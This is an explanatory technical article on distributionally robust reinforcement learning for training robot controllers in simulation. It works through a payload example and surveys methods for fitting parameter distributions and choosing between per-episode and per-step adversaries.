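# Distributionally robust reinforcement learning over simulator parameters

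## Average return, worst case, and the worst distribution near a nominal one

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning over simulator parameters trains robot controllers in simulation when nobody knows exactly what physical conditions the real machine will meet. The designer chooses a best-guess probability distribution over quantities such as mass and friction, defines a neighbourhood of distributions around it, and trains the controller to maximise its average return under the worst distribution in that neighbourhood. The method lies between two simpler ones, which train for the average over the best guess and for the single worst case.

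### Policies, returns and the reality gap

A policy is the rule that turns a robot's observations into its next action, for instance joint angles into motor commands. Today it is usually a neural network, and reinforcement learning improves it by trial and error. The designer writes a reward function that scores every time step, for example by adding points for progress towards a shelf and subtracting many for dropping a box. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode, often with later rewards discounted. Starting positions and noise make the return vary between attempts, so training tries to maximize its expected value.

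Trial and error on a physical machine is slow and breaks things, so most of it happens in a physics engine such as MuJoCo or Bullet. The user sets many physical quantities in these programs, such as masses, friction coefficients, motor strength, and the delay between a command and the movement. A setting $\xi$ gives a value for each of these quantities, and $J(\pi, \xi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the simulator runs at that setting. The same command moves a heavy arm less than a light one, so each setting is in effect a different environment. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the simulator as a family of Markov decision processes (MDPs), one for each value of $\xi$. An MDP is the standard model of sequential decisions under chance, and it consists of states, actions, rewards, and the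 probability of each next state given the current state and action.

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, describes several ways a policy trained only at the single most plausible simulator setting can fail on hardware. Friction is hard to model and simulators often have too little of it, so the learned motor commands may be too weak to get the robot moving. Errors in the estimated parameters can make the controlled system unstable, which endangers the robot and anyone near it. The learner may also exploit errors in the physics engine, because return gained that way counts as much as any other.

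The mismatch is usually called the reality gap. Muratore and colleagues attribute it to physical effects that the simulator omits, inaccurate parameter values, and the engine's numerical integration. Varying $\xi$ during training directly addresses the inaccurate parameter values. It helps with missing physics only when a parameter change happens to resemble the missing effect.

### Three objectives

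The most common remedy is domain randomization. The designer chooses a nominal distribution $p_0$ over settings, the simulator draws a fresh $\xi$ from it at the start of each episode, and the learner maximizes the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_0}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

There is decent evidence that this works better than training at one setting. Muratore and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lowrey and co-workers carefully identified the parameters of a three-fingered positioning device. A policy trained only on the identified model transferred to the hardware, but policies trained on an ensemble of models were more robust to modelling errors.

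A setting with a small nominal probability contributes little to the average return, so a policy can fail there completely and still score well. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, consider this unacceptable where safety or regulation requires good performance in such rare conditions and nobody can validate the policy adequately beforehand. Widening $p_0$ gives the extremes more weight. However, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy optimized across widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe everywhere and so behave conservatively even on the nominal robot.

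Minimax training drops the probabilities. The designer supplies only a range $\Xi$ of possible settings, and each policy counts for what it earns at its worst one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\xi \in \Xi}\; J(\pi, \xi)$$

The worst-case objective depends heavily on where the parameter range ends. Lanier and colleagues give a small example in which an adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of which is locked, and the robot is penalized if it tries to fetch the bowl and fails. In deployment the bowl will always be in a cabinet that opens, so the robot should always try. But the adversary can put weight on the locked cabinet, and the robot's best response is then to try less often or give up. A similar problem arises with any range that includes an impossible setting. If every policy scores equally badly there, the minimum is the same for all of them, and the objective no longer distinguishes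 a good policy from a useless one.

The distributionally robust objective keeps the nominal distribution and lets an imagined adversary distort it within limits:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{q\,:\,D(q,\,p_0)\,\le\,\text{radius}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim q}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

$D$ is some measure of how far the distribution $q$ is from $p_0$. All distributions within the radius form the ambiguity set, or ball. The inner problem is to minimize over $q$ for a fixed policy, and the outer problem is to maximize over policies. The adversary chooses $q$ but not the value of $\xi$ in each episode, which the simulator still draws at random, from $q$ instead of $p_0$.

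If the conditions in deployment follow some distribution inside the ball, and the simulator is otherwise accurate, then the average return in deployment cannot fall below the value of the inner problem. This bound applies to the average over many episodes, so the return in a single episode can still fall below it.

### A robot with an uncertain payload

For example, suppose a robot carries boxes of 1 to 5 kg and cannot weigh them beforehand. The payload is the only uncertain parameter and stays constant during an episode. There are two trained policies, a fast one (A) and a cautious one (B). Their expected returns, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

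| Payload | Nominal probability | Return of A (fast) | Return of B (cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.1 | 100 | 75 |
| 2 kg | 0.2 | 100 | 75 |
| 3 kg | 0.4 | 95 | 75 |
| 4 kg | 0.2 | 70 | 72 |
| 5 kg | 0.1 | 10 | 60 |

The nominal average is $0.1\cdot100 + 0.2\cdot100 + 0.4\cdot95 + 0.2\cdot70 + 0.1\cdot10 = 83$ for A and 72.9 for B, so domain randomization ranks A higher by 10.1, although A nearly always fails with the heaviest box. The minimum is 10 for A and 60 for B, so minimax training ranks B higher by 50, and would still do so if 5 kg boxes appeared only once a year.

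For the distributionally robust objective, the answer depends on the radius. A crude way to measure the radius is total variation distance, the total amount of probability $t$ that the adversary moves, regardless of which payloads it moves between. The adversary lowers A's average most by moving probability to 5 kg from the 1 kg and 2 kg boxes, where A's return is 100. Each unit moved lowers the average by 90 points, and the two boxes have a combined probability of 0.3, so the worst average for A is $83 - 90t$ up to $t = 0.3$. Against B, the adversary's best move is from a payload with a return of 75 to one with a return of 60, so the worst average for B is $72.9 - 15t$ up to $t = 0.7$.

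| Probability moved, $t$ | Worst average of A | Worst average of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 72.9 |
| 0.1 | 74 | 71.4 |
| 0.2 | 65 | 69.9 |
| 0.3 | 56 | 68.4 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 65.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 60 |

The two lines cross where $75t = 10.1$, at $t \approx 0.135$. The choice between the policies therefore depends on whether boxes of 5 kg could make up about 23.5% of the load, when the estimate is 10%. An engineer can at least discuss that with the people who run the warehouse. Someone who can't rule it out should take B, giving up about ten points of nominal return, and someone who finds it far-fetched should take A. Other distances assign a different size to the same shift, which moves the crossing point.

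An adversary is useful because the payload at which the policy does worst can change during training. A policy that has learned to grip hard enough for 5 kg may start to crush the light boxes, and the harmful shift is then towards 1 kg. Solving the inner problem again for each new policy finds the new harmful direction, whereas a distribution skewed by hand stays fixed. With the two policies here, one could raise the nominal probability of 5 kg by hand and use ordinary domain randomization, because both are weakest at the same payload.

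### What happens at the two ends of the radius

The first and last rows of the second table reproduce the averages and the minima exactly, and this holds in general.

At radius 0 the ball contains only $p_0$, provided that $D$ is zero only for identical distributions. The inner minimization then has only one candidate, so the objective reduces to that of domain randomization. *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that optimization problems in general reduce to ordinary stochastic ones when the set contains a single distribution.

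An average cannot be lower than its smallest value, so whatever $q$ the adversary chooses, $\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}[J(\pi,\xi)]$ is at least the minimum of $J(\pi, \xi)$ over the settings to which $q$ gives any probability. Equality holds when $q$ puts all its probability on the worst setting. Once the radius is large enough for the ball to contain that point mass, the inner problem returns the minimum, and the objective becomes minimax training. In the payload example this happens at $t = 0.9$, when the adversary has moved everything except the 0.1 that was already at 5 kg. Between the two ends, a larger ball contains every smaller one, so the worst average of a fixed policy can only fall or stay level as the radius grows.

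The minimum in this argument is taken over the settings that the ball can reach, which may not include every setting that can occur. If $D$ only allows the adversary to reweight payloads that already have some nominal probability, a 7 kg box with zero nominal probability will not appear in training, however large the radius. A distance that lets probability move to new values can include it. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, point out that under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of reweighting, a point mass is infinitely far from a continuous distribution. With such a distance, the worst average over a continuous parameter approaches the minimum as the radius grows but does not reach it at any finite radius.

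### Where the idea comes from

Worst-case planning entered modern decision theory around 1950, decades before robot learning, with Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which ranks each option by its worst outcome. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the history of the optimization methods. In 1955 Beale and Dantzig independently introduced stochastic programming, which minimizes an expected loss under a known distribution. Domain randomization has the same form but maximizes an expected return. In practice the distribution is rarely known, and an optimizer tends to select decisions that look good because of errors in the assumed distribution, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Robust optimization, which Soyster proposed in 1973, replaces the distribution with a set of possible values and guards against the worst of them. Researchers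 neglected the idea until the late 1990s, and many who then took it up found it too conservative because it treats every value in the set alike.

The intermediate form grew out of work by Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. He chose the order that does best under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Most early work on distributionally robust optimization also defined the ambiguity set through moments. But very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so such a set always contains some implausible ones. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this drawback led Ben-Tal and co-workers in 2013, and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, to define the set as a neighbourhood of a reference distribution. This definition introduced the radius, which can be reduced until the set contains only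 the reference.

The objective also has a justification unrelated to computation. In Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls over an urn with unknown proportions, even when the unknown urn offers equal or better odds. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Gilboa and Schmeidler formalized it in 1989 with a theory in which a decision-maker maximizes the lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. Kuhn and colleagues count this theory among the foundations of the field. How far a finding about human preferences should guide the training of a robot is debatable, but the rule is a recognized way to choose under unknown probabilities and not just an engineering compromise.

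In sequential decision-making, too, the worst-case version came first. Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, date the robust MDP to two independent works of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. A robust MDP has a set of possible transition probabilities, and its solution is the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, explain that this approach often proved too cautious because the set cannot express probabilistic information about the parameters, even when such information exists.

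*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) treats the unknown parameters as random, with a distribution that is itself unknown but must respect a series of nested confidence sets. In the payload example, the engineer might say that the load is 3 kg with probability at least 0.4, between 2 and 4 kg with probability at least 0.8, and certainly between 1 and 5 kg. Many distributions satisfy these conditions, including the nominal one. The worst of them puts 0.4 on 3 kg, 0.4 on 4 kg and 0.2 on 5 kg. Policy A then averages 68 and policy B 70.8, so B does slightly better. The stated probabilities alone determine the size of this set, which has no centre or radius. Later researchers introduced neighbourhoods. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) covers ambiguity sets built from moments and statistical distances, and Derman and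 Mannor use a ball around an empirical distribution of transition models.

Xu and Mannor also proved that their problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP, which can be solved in polynomial time under mild conditions. Their objective also applies to simulator parameters, but the exact algorithm doesn't simply carry over. As Yu and Xu restate the argument, the reduction requires the uncertain parameters to be independent from state to state and treats repeated visits to a state as visits to different states, so the expected return depends only on the mean of the parameters. The mass of a 5 kg box violates both conditions because it stays the same throughout the episode. Yu and Xu also mention the version in which the parameters are fixed once and for all, which they find attractive for statistical reasons but hard to solve.

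The 2021 review by Muratore and colleagues connects the idea to domain randomization. It places distributional robustness within robust control and covers it among the fields related to sim-to-real transfer, separately from its classification of randomization methods. As Muratore and colleagues describe it, the designer looks for the worst probabilistic model in an ambiguity set, then for the policy that is optimal under that model, and in practice alternates between the two. Limiting the search to the set restricts the adversary, which prevents overly conservative policies. They write that the ambiguity set "closely relates to the distribution over domain parameters", where "domain parameters" means simulator parameters, and give the example of a Kullback–Leibler ball around a nominal distribution.

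In the distributionally robust objective, the distribution from domain randomization is the nominal distribution at the centre of the ball, and the ambiguity set is the collection of alternative distributions around it. A designer can widen the nominal distribution or enlarge the ball. Widening the nominal distribution exposes every policy to the same additional heavy boxes, whereas enlarging the ball exposes each policy to more of whatever conditions it handles worst.

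In their review, Muratore and colleagues also warn about adversarial randomization, in which an opponent disturbs the simulation during training. They observe that an unrestricted opponent can always create scenarios in which the policy cannot succeed, and that the limit on its power is another sensitive quantity to tune. A ball around $p_0$ is one way to set this limit, and its radius is then the quantity to tune.

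Kim and Sreenath formulate the combination for simulated dynamics. They assign a prior weight to each simulator in a finite ensemble with different physical parameters. The adversary may choose any other weights within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prior, and a policy's score is its expected return under the worst such choice. With the prior as $p_0$ and the adversary's weights as $q$, this is the distributionally robust objective over a finite list of settings, which has the same form as the problem with the five payloads.

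## Specifying the nominal distribution and what the adversary may change

The ambiguity set is a ball centered on the nominal distribution, so a poor nominal distribution puts the whole set in the wrong place. The designer also has to decide whether the distribution describes variation across a fleet of robots or uncertainty about a single robot that nobody has measured, and whether the adversary chooses once per episode or at every time step. These decisions can reverse the ranking of two policies even when the distance measure and radius stay the same.

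### Where the nominal distribution comes from

The nominal distribution is usually uniform over a range set by hand for each parameter. Tsai, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *DROID* that friction, stiffness and damping are hard to measure, and that engineers who tune these ranges by hand easily make them too wide. The policy then trains partly in environments that could not exist. Wide ranges also weaken the theoretical guarantees. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) tighten a bound by Chen and co-workers on how much return a policy trained with uniform randomization can lose compared with the best policy for the real system. With $M$ clearly distinguishable candidate simulators and episodes of $H$ steps, the bound grows as $M^3\log(MH)$, so each implausible candidate loosens it. An adversary makes the problem worse, as in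 the locked cabinet example.

If several units are at hand, the engineer can measure them and take the observed proportions as $p_0$. Suppose the engineer weighs ten boxes from the warehouse. If 10% of all boxes weigh 5 kg, a random sample of ten contains no 5 kg box with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. In that case the estimated $p_0$ gives 5 kg zero probability, and so does every distribution in a ball that only permits reweighting. The engineer can avoid this by adding a small probability by hand for every payload up to the rated load.

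Joint friction is hard to measure directly, but it affects how the robot moves, so it can be estimated from logged motion. DROID does this for a robot arm that opens a cabinet door. A person guides the arm through the motion once, the arm repeats it ten times, and sensors in the joints record the torques. DROID then draws candidate parameter settings from a normal distribution, replays the motion in the simulator with each one, and compares the simulated torques with the recorded ones. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, refits the distribution to the settings with the smallest mismatch, and the process repeats until the distribution settles. The final distribution serves as $p_0$. With DROID, Tsai and colleagues report a much higher success rate on the real door than with standard domain randomization or a single identified setting.

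The mean of such a fit may be good, but its spread is a poor guide to how much the parameters vary. As Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) explain in *DROPO*, a search that minimizes the average mismatch does best by putting all the probability on the single best-matching setting. Suppose a log covers ten boxes in exactly the nominal proportions of the payload example. The mean squared difference from the logged boxes is 1.2 kg² for a simulated payload of 3 kg, 2.2 for 2 or 4 kg, and 5.2 for 1 or 5 kg. A point mass at 3 kg therefore has an average mismatch of 1.2, while the true distribution has twice that, $0.4\cdot1.2 + 0.4\cdot2.2 + 0.2\cdot5.2 = 2.4$.

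Maximum likelihood does not have this defect. A point mass at 3 kg assigns probability zero to the 5 kg box, and therefore to the entire log. The likelihood is highest when the distribution matches the observed proportions.

DROPO applies the principle to trajectories. For each logged state and action, the algorithm draws parameter values from the current candidate distribution, sets the simulator to the logged state with each value, and executes the logged action. It fits a normal distribution to the simulated next states and scores the real next state by its likelihood under that distribution. CMA-ES then adjusts the mean and variance of each parameter to raise the total score. The method also adds a fixed variance for observation noise. If this variance is too small, CMA-ES makes $p_0$ too wide in order to account for sensor noise. If it is too large, it accounts for all the differences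 between simulated and real next states, and $p_0$ shrinks to a point. Tiboni and colleagues raise the variance until the error between simulated and real trajectories stops falling noticeably.

DROPO was tested on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With data from one robot with fixed masses, the fitted standard deviations fell to the lower limit of the search, 0.00001 kg. When three of the masses were redrawn every 25 time steps with a standard deviation of 0.25 kg, DROPO recovered the spread and DROID did not. In a third test, the simulator's torso was 1 kg too light and the fit could not change it. The data again came from one fixed robot, but the fit gave the other three masses standard deviations of 0.67, 0.21 and 0.83 kg, and policies trained on this distribution performed almost as well as one trained in the correct simulator. Large fitted standard deviations can therefore mean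 that the robots differ or that the simulator is wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from the fitted values alone.

A narrow fit can also mislead. Tiboni and colleagues ran DROPO and DROID on a single trajectory of about 13 seconds from a real box-pushing task with a Franka Panda arm. Along one axis, DROPO put the box's centre of mass 12 mm to one side of the middle and DROID put it 28 mm to the other, both with standard deviations below a tenth of a millimetre. At least one of these estimates must be wrong by hundreds of times its own standard deviation. The policies trained on DROPO's fit still pushed the box more accurately than the others, so the fit was useful for training, but its spread is not a reliable measure of uncertainty. DROPO also truncates the fitted distribution at two standard deviations, so an adversary that only reweights this distribution cannot reach parameters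 beyond that point.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that a likelihood fit should in fact collapse when all the data come from one robot. They assume that some setting $\xi^*$ reproduces the robot exactly, and in addition that:

- transition probabilities are bounded and vary continuously with $\xi$;
- the fit searches a closed and bounded region of means and covariances;
- every logged transition has at least some fixed positive probability under every candidate distribution;
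- only the point mass at $\xi^*$ reproduces the robot's behaviour on the states and actions in the data.

As the amount of data grows, the fitted mean then converges in probability to $\xi^*$ and the fitted covariance to zero. If the log-likelihood also changes at a bounded rate as the mean and covariance vary, both converge with probability one.

The third assumption excludes normally distributed noise, whose density has no positive lower bound, but a weaker condition on the tails is enough for convergence in probability. Whether the fourth assumption holds depends on the logged data. Tiboni and colleagues note that a demonstration cannot reveal the friction of an object that does not move in it. Without the fourth assumption, the estimate only approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well, and the theorem does not bound the size of that set. If no simulator setting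 reproduces the robot's behavior, the fit approaches the available distribution that best explains the data, which may still have some spread, as with the faulty torso.

When $p_0$ is a point mass, an adversary that can only reweight $p_0$ cannot change it, so the divergence ball contains only $p_0$ at any radius. The ball therefore adds less robustness as the designer collects more data from one robot and $p_0$ narrows. A designer who still distrusts the simulator must deliberately keep $p_0$ wide or choose a distance that lets probability move to settings to which $p_0$ gives no probability.

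### A fleet, a single robot, or a belief

For a fleet, $p_0$ gives the proportion of robots, or of boxes, at each parameter setting in the population. The ball contains other proportions that might occur in deployment. The guarantee then applies to the fleet's average return, so a few robots can fail every time without violating it.

A single robot has one true setting $\xi^*$, so its distribution is a point mass at $\xi^*$. With a finite list of settings, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of this point mass from the nominal distribution is $\ln(1/p_0(\xi^*))$. In the payload example, this is $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$ if every box weighs 3 kg and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ if every box weighs 5 kg. If the engineer instead records weights in steps of 10 g and divides each probability evenly among a hundred finer values, the divergence for a value near 5 kg rises to $\ln 1000 \approx 6.91$, even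 though the box has not changed. If $p_0$ is continuous, the divergence is infinite, as Kim and Sreenath point out, and the true setting lies outside every KL ball.

Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability moves and how far, does not have this problem. The distance from $p_0$ to a point mass is the average distance the probability must move, which is 0.8 kg for a point mass at 3 kg, 1.2 kg at 2 or 4 kg, and 2.0 kg at 1 or 5 kg. Weighing the payload more finely hardly changes these distances. A ball of radius 2 kg contains all five point masses, so its guarantee covers a single robot whichever of the five payloads it carries. However, any ball that covers every setting considered possible for one robot also contains the point mass at the worst of them, so the objective becomes minimax training over those settings.

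A KL ball still gives a weaker guarantee for a single robot, by limiting the nominal probability that the policy earns less than its worst-case average. Let $V$ be the policy's worst average return over a ball of radius $\rho$, and let $S$ be the set of settings where it earns less than $V$. Conditioning $p_0$ on $S$ gives a distribution whose KL divergence from $p_0$ is $\ln(1/p_0(S))$ and whose average return is below $V$. This distribution must lie outside the ball, so $p_0(S) < e^{-\rho}$. With $\rho = 3$, the nominal probability of earning less than $V$ is below 5%.

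That is reassuring only if $p_0$ is a belief about how plausible each setting is for this particular robot. The ball then contains the beliefs that other sensible engineers might hold. The guarantee is that anyone whose belief lies in the ball expects at least $V$ from the policy, but the actual robot may still achieve less.

Given the box-pushing result, a likelihood fit to one robot is a poor source for a belief about the parameters. Bayesian methods try to infer such a belief directly. BayesSim, which Tiboni and colleagues used for comparison, trains a neural network in simulation to infer a distribution over parameters from a trajectory. On noiseless data from a single Hopper, its posterior had standard deviations of 0.54 to 0.71 kg, so it represented some uncertainty, but two of the four means were off by more than 1 kg. On the real box, one version placed the centre of mass more than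 20 cm from the middle, well outside the box. Posteriors from such a network therefore need checking as much as hand-set ranges do.

### One choice per episode or a new one at every step

For example, an episode might have two steps on a floor whose friction is either low or high. With low friction, the robot loses one point at the first step because its wheels slip on starting. With high friction, it loses one point at the second step, when it slides a box into place. The robot loses exactly 1 point if friction is fixed for the whole episode, but it loses 2 if an adversary can choose friction anew at each step, because the adversary picks low and then high.

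Restricting the adversary to a ball around the nominal distribution narrows the gap between choosing once per episode and choosing at each step, but does not close it. Let both frictions have nominal probability 0.5 and let the adversary raise either to 0.7. If it chooses one distribution for the whole episode, with probability $q$ on one of the frictions, the expected cost is $q + (1-q) = 1$ for every $q$. If it chooses separately at each step, the expected cost is $0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4$. The additional 0.4 comes entirely from letting the floor change during the episode.

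Some parameters, such as wind or motor temperature, change during an episode, but the mass of a box does not. For a constant parameter, per-step ambiguity still gives a valid lower bound on the return, because the adversary can make the same choice at every step. However, the bound is too pessimistic, and a policy trained on it may guard against a box whose properties change during the episode, such as one that is heavy during the lift and fragile when set down.

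Researchers accept this pessimism because it makes dynamic programming possible. Let $V(s)$ now be the best worst-case return from state $s$ onwards, $P_\xi$ the simulator's transition probabilities, $\gamma$ the discount applied to later rewards, and $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ the distributions available to the adversary at state $s$ and action $a$. Then

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{q \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim q}\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_\xi(\cdot|s,a)}\big[V(s')\big] \Big].$$

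Each minimization involves one state and one action, and its outcome does not restrict the adversary anywhere else, so one can work backwards from the last step. Sets that factorize in this way are called rectangular. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, note that without this property the solution of the equation generally differs from the true worst-case return. On the two-step floor, working backwards gives 1 for each step, a total of 2 that no actual floor produces.

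According to Li and colleagues, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed that when the adversary's choices are coupled, computing the worst-case return of even a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. The result holds for finitely many states and a set of transition probabilities described by linear inequalities.

The inner problem of the distributionally robust objective is easy to solve for a fixed policy and a finite list of settings, even though a parameter drawn once per episode couples all the steps. One can estimate $J(\pi,\xi_k)$ by running the simulator at each setting $\xi_k$, then minimize $\sum_k q_k J(\pi,\xi_k)$ over the ball. The sum is linear in the weights $q_k$ and the usual balls are convex, so standard solvers find the minimum.

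Here the adversary mixes whole episodes, each with constant physics, and the simulator handles the coupling between steps. If the adversary instead blended low and high friction into one set of transition probabilities and kept that blend for $T$ steps, the probability of a trajectory would be a product of $T$ blended factors. The return would then be a polynomial in the weights, of degree up to $T$ and possibly with many local minima. Mixing whole episodes is easier, but the estimates of $J$ are noisy, and when probability can move to new settings, the adversary has to search for bad ones. Finding the best policy also remains difficult. Kim and Sreenath's algorithm, RAPO, combines ambiguity over whole episodes with ambiguity at each step.

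Per-step sets are also somewhat less convenient with continuous states, where the learner must approximate $V$ with a function. Li and colleagues describe a known case in which the approximate updates diverge even when that function is linear. An earlier remedy requires that the adversary never multiply a nominal transition probability by as much as $1/\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the adversary can raise a probability by only about 1%. Li and colleagues instead start from a finite list of simulators, such as one for each of several parameter values, and let the adversary choose new mixing weights at every state. Their method needs no such limit on the adversary, and the number of samples it requires grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error. Their theory assumes finitely many actions, so continuous motor commands would need discretizing. Their examples include a drone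 in changing wind, which the set suits well, and a robot arm with unknown link masses, for which the set is needlessly pessimistic.

### A risk measure instead of a per-step adversary

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to train against per-step ambiguity without computing an adversary's choices. Their framework, RAMU, starts from a distribution $\mu_{s,a}$ over transition models at each state and action. With simulator parameters, one could draw $\xi$ from $p_0$ and use $P_\xi$ as the model. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Ordinary averaging over models would use an expectation where RAMU has a risk measure $\mathcal{R}$:

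$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathcal{R}_{p \sim \mu_{s,a}}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p,\; a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] \Big).$$

The allowed risk measures, called coherent distortion risk measures, sort the possible values and give the low ones more weight according to a fixed rule. One of them is CVaR at level $\alpha$, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. By a duality theorem, every such measure equals the lowest expectation over some convex set of reweightings of $\mu_{s,a}$. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies no nominal probability by more than $1/\alpha$. Choosing $\mathcal{R}$ therefore fixes the shape and size of the set at every state and action, and the formula directly computes the expectation under the worst distribution in it. The update is also a contraction, meaning it multiplies the largest difference between two candidate functions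 $Q$ by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to one solution.

In their experiments, Queeney and Benosman generate five alternative next states for each recorded transition. They stretch or shrink each coordinate of the observed state change by a random amount of up to 20%, rather than varying physical parameters. They then compute the resulting values, sort them and take a weighted sum, using a risk measure called the Wang transform with parameter 0.75. This gives the lowest value a weight of about 0.46 and the others 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, where a plain average would give each 0.2. The method needs only one training environment because it only changes how the learner evaluates data.

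Policies were trained on five simulated control tasks with a limit on expected safety costs, then tested with altered physical parameters, such as a longer pole or a denser torso.

| Training method | Met the safety limit | Reward relative to safe RL |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RL in one environment | 51% | 1.00 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 |
| RAMU with the Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 |
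| Domain randomization over the parameter varied in the test | 76% | 1.14 |
| Domain randomization over a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary that disturbs actions | 82% | 1.05 |

Most of RAMU's gain in safety came from considering several models, and risk aversion added six percentage points. Domain randomization earned the most reward when it varied the right parameter and lost nearly all its benefit when it varied the wrong one, so the list of parameters in $p_0$ can matter more than their ranges. The test parameters stayed constant within each episode, so per-step ambiguity helped against constant errors here. The comparison did not include a once-per-episode adversary, so it is unclear whether one would have kept more of the reward.

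*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compares RAMU, which guards against the worst distribution over transition models, with a method that guards against the worst transition model. The stricter method met the safety limit in 87% of test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, but earned slightly less reward.

### Policies that infer the parameters

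A parameter that stays constant for an episode affects what the policy observes, so a policy with access to its recent observations can estimate it. Suppose a third policy, C, lifts each box slowly at first and estimates its weight from the motor current, which lowers its return by three points. It then behaves like A up to 3 kg and like B above, for returns of 97, 97, 92, 69 and 57. Its nominal average is 85.4, compared with 83 for A. If the adversary can move a probability of 0.2, measured by total variation, C's worst average is $85.4 - 0.2\cdot 40 = 77.4$, compared with 65 for A and 69.9 for B. B has a higher worst average than C only when the adversary can move more than 0.55. Much of the apparent conflict between average and worst-case performance came from considering only policies that could not estimate the weight.

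Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, tested this idea on a standard control benchmark and a real Franka arm that pushed a box. A second network estimated the physical conditions from recent transitions and passed the estimate to the policy. The researchers compared three ways of training this network: on the true simulator parameters, on predictions of the next state, and on the policy's own objective. All three beat ordinary domain randomization in every setting, though the best one depended on the task.

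This advantage depends on feedback. In another experiment by Tiboni and colleagues, a robot had to choose its entire stroke before hitting a hockey puck. DROPO's fitted distribution was then no better than DROID's near-point estimate, and they attribute this to the policy's inability to react once the stroke had begun.

Letting the adversary choose new physics at every step removes much of the incentive to learn, because evidence that the box was heavy a moment ago does not limit what the adversary can choose next. For rectangular sets of the kind Li and colleagues study, there is therefore an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Someone who wants the robot to identify its payload should instead let the adversary choose once per episode.

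For the once-per-episode problem, a minimax theorem describes the robust policy further. Suppose the robot may randomize by drawing one of several policies at the start of an episode, the ball is convex and compact, and the returns satisfy suitable continuity and compactness conditions. Then the order of the two optimizations does not matter:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{q} \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}[J(\pi,\xi)] \;=\; \min_{q} \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}[J(\pi,\xi)].$$

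Statisticians call the distribution $q^*$ that attains the minimum on the right a least favourable distribution. No policy has an average return above the common value under $q^*$. The robust policy's average return is at least that value under every distribution in the ball, including $q^*$, so the policy is a best response to $q^*$. It therefore also solves ordinary domain randomization with $q^*$ in place of $p_0$.

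With policies A, B and C and a permitted shift of 0.2, one such distribution, $q^*$, moves a total probability of 0.2 from the 1 kg and 2 kg boxes to the 5 kg box, raising the latter's probability from 0.1 to 0.3. Policy C is the best response to $q^*$. A policy with memory uses $q^*$ as its prior belief. If it observes a tug that is three times as likely with a 5 kg box as with any other, its probability for the 5 kg box should rise to 56%, compared with 25% if it had started from $p_0$.

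Knowing $q^*$ is not always enough to find the robust policy. Suppose one policy earns 100 with light boxes and 0 with heavy ones, another does the reverse, and the adversary may choose any proportions. Then $q^*$ is half light and half heavy boxes, and both policies are best responses to it, averaging 50. But each earns 0 if all the boxes are the kind it handles badly, and only choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an average of 50. Training on a fixed $q^*$ could return either policy or the even mixture.

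A robot's belief about its conditions may go wrong during an episode because the model that updates it is imperfect. *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) places the ambiguity in this belief. Its group distributionally robust MDP sorts tasks into groups, with a fixed distribution over tasks within each group. The agent starts with equal belief in every group and updates it from observations by Bayes' rule. At each step the adversary may replace the current belief with the worst one in a set around it, and the policy maximizes the return under those replacements. The method is meant to avoid, for instance, a self-driving car that treats every human driver as aggressive whatever it has just observed, and waits until the road is empty.

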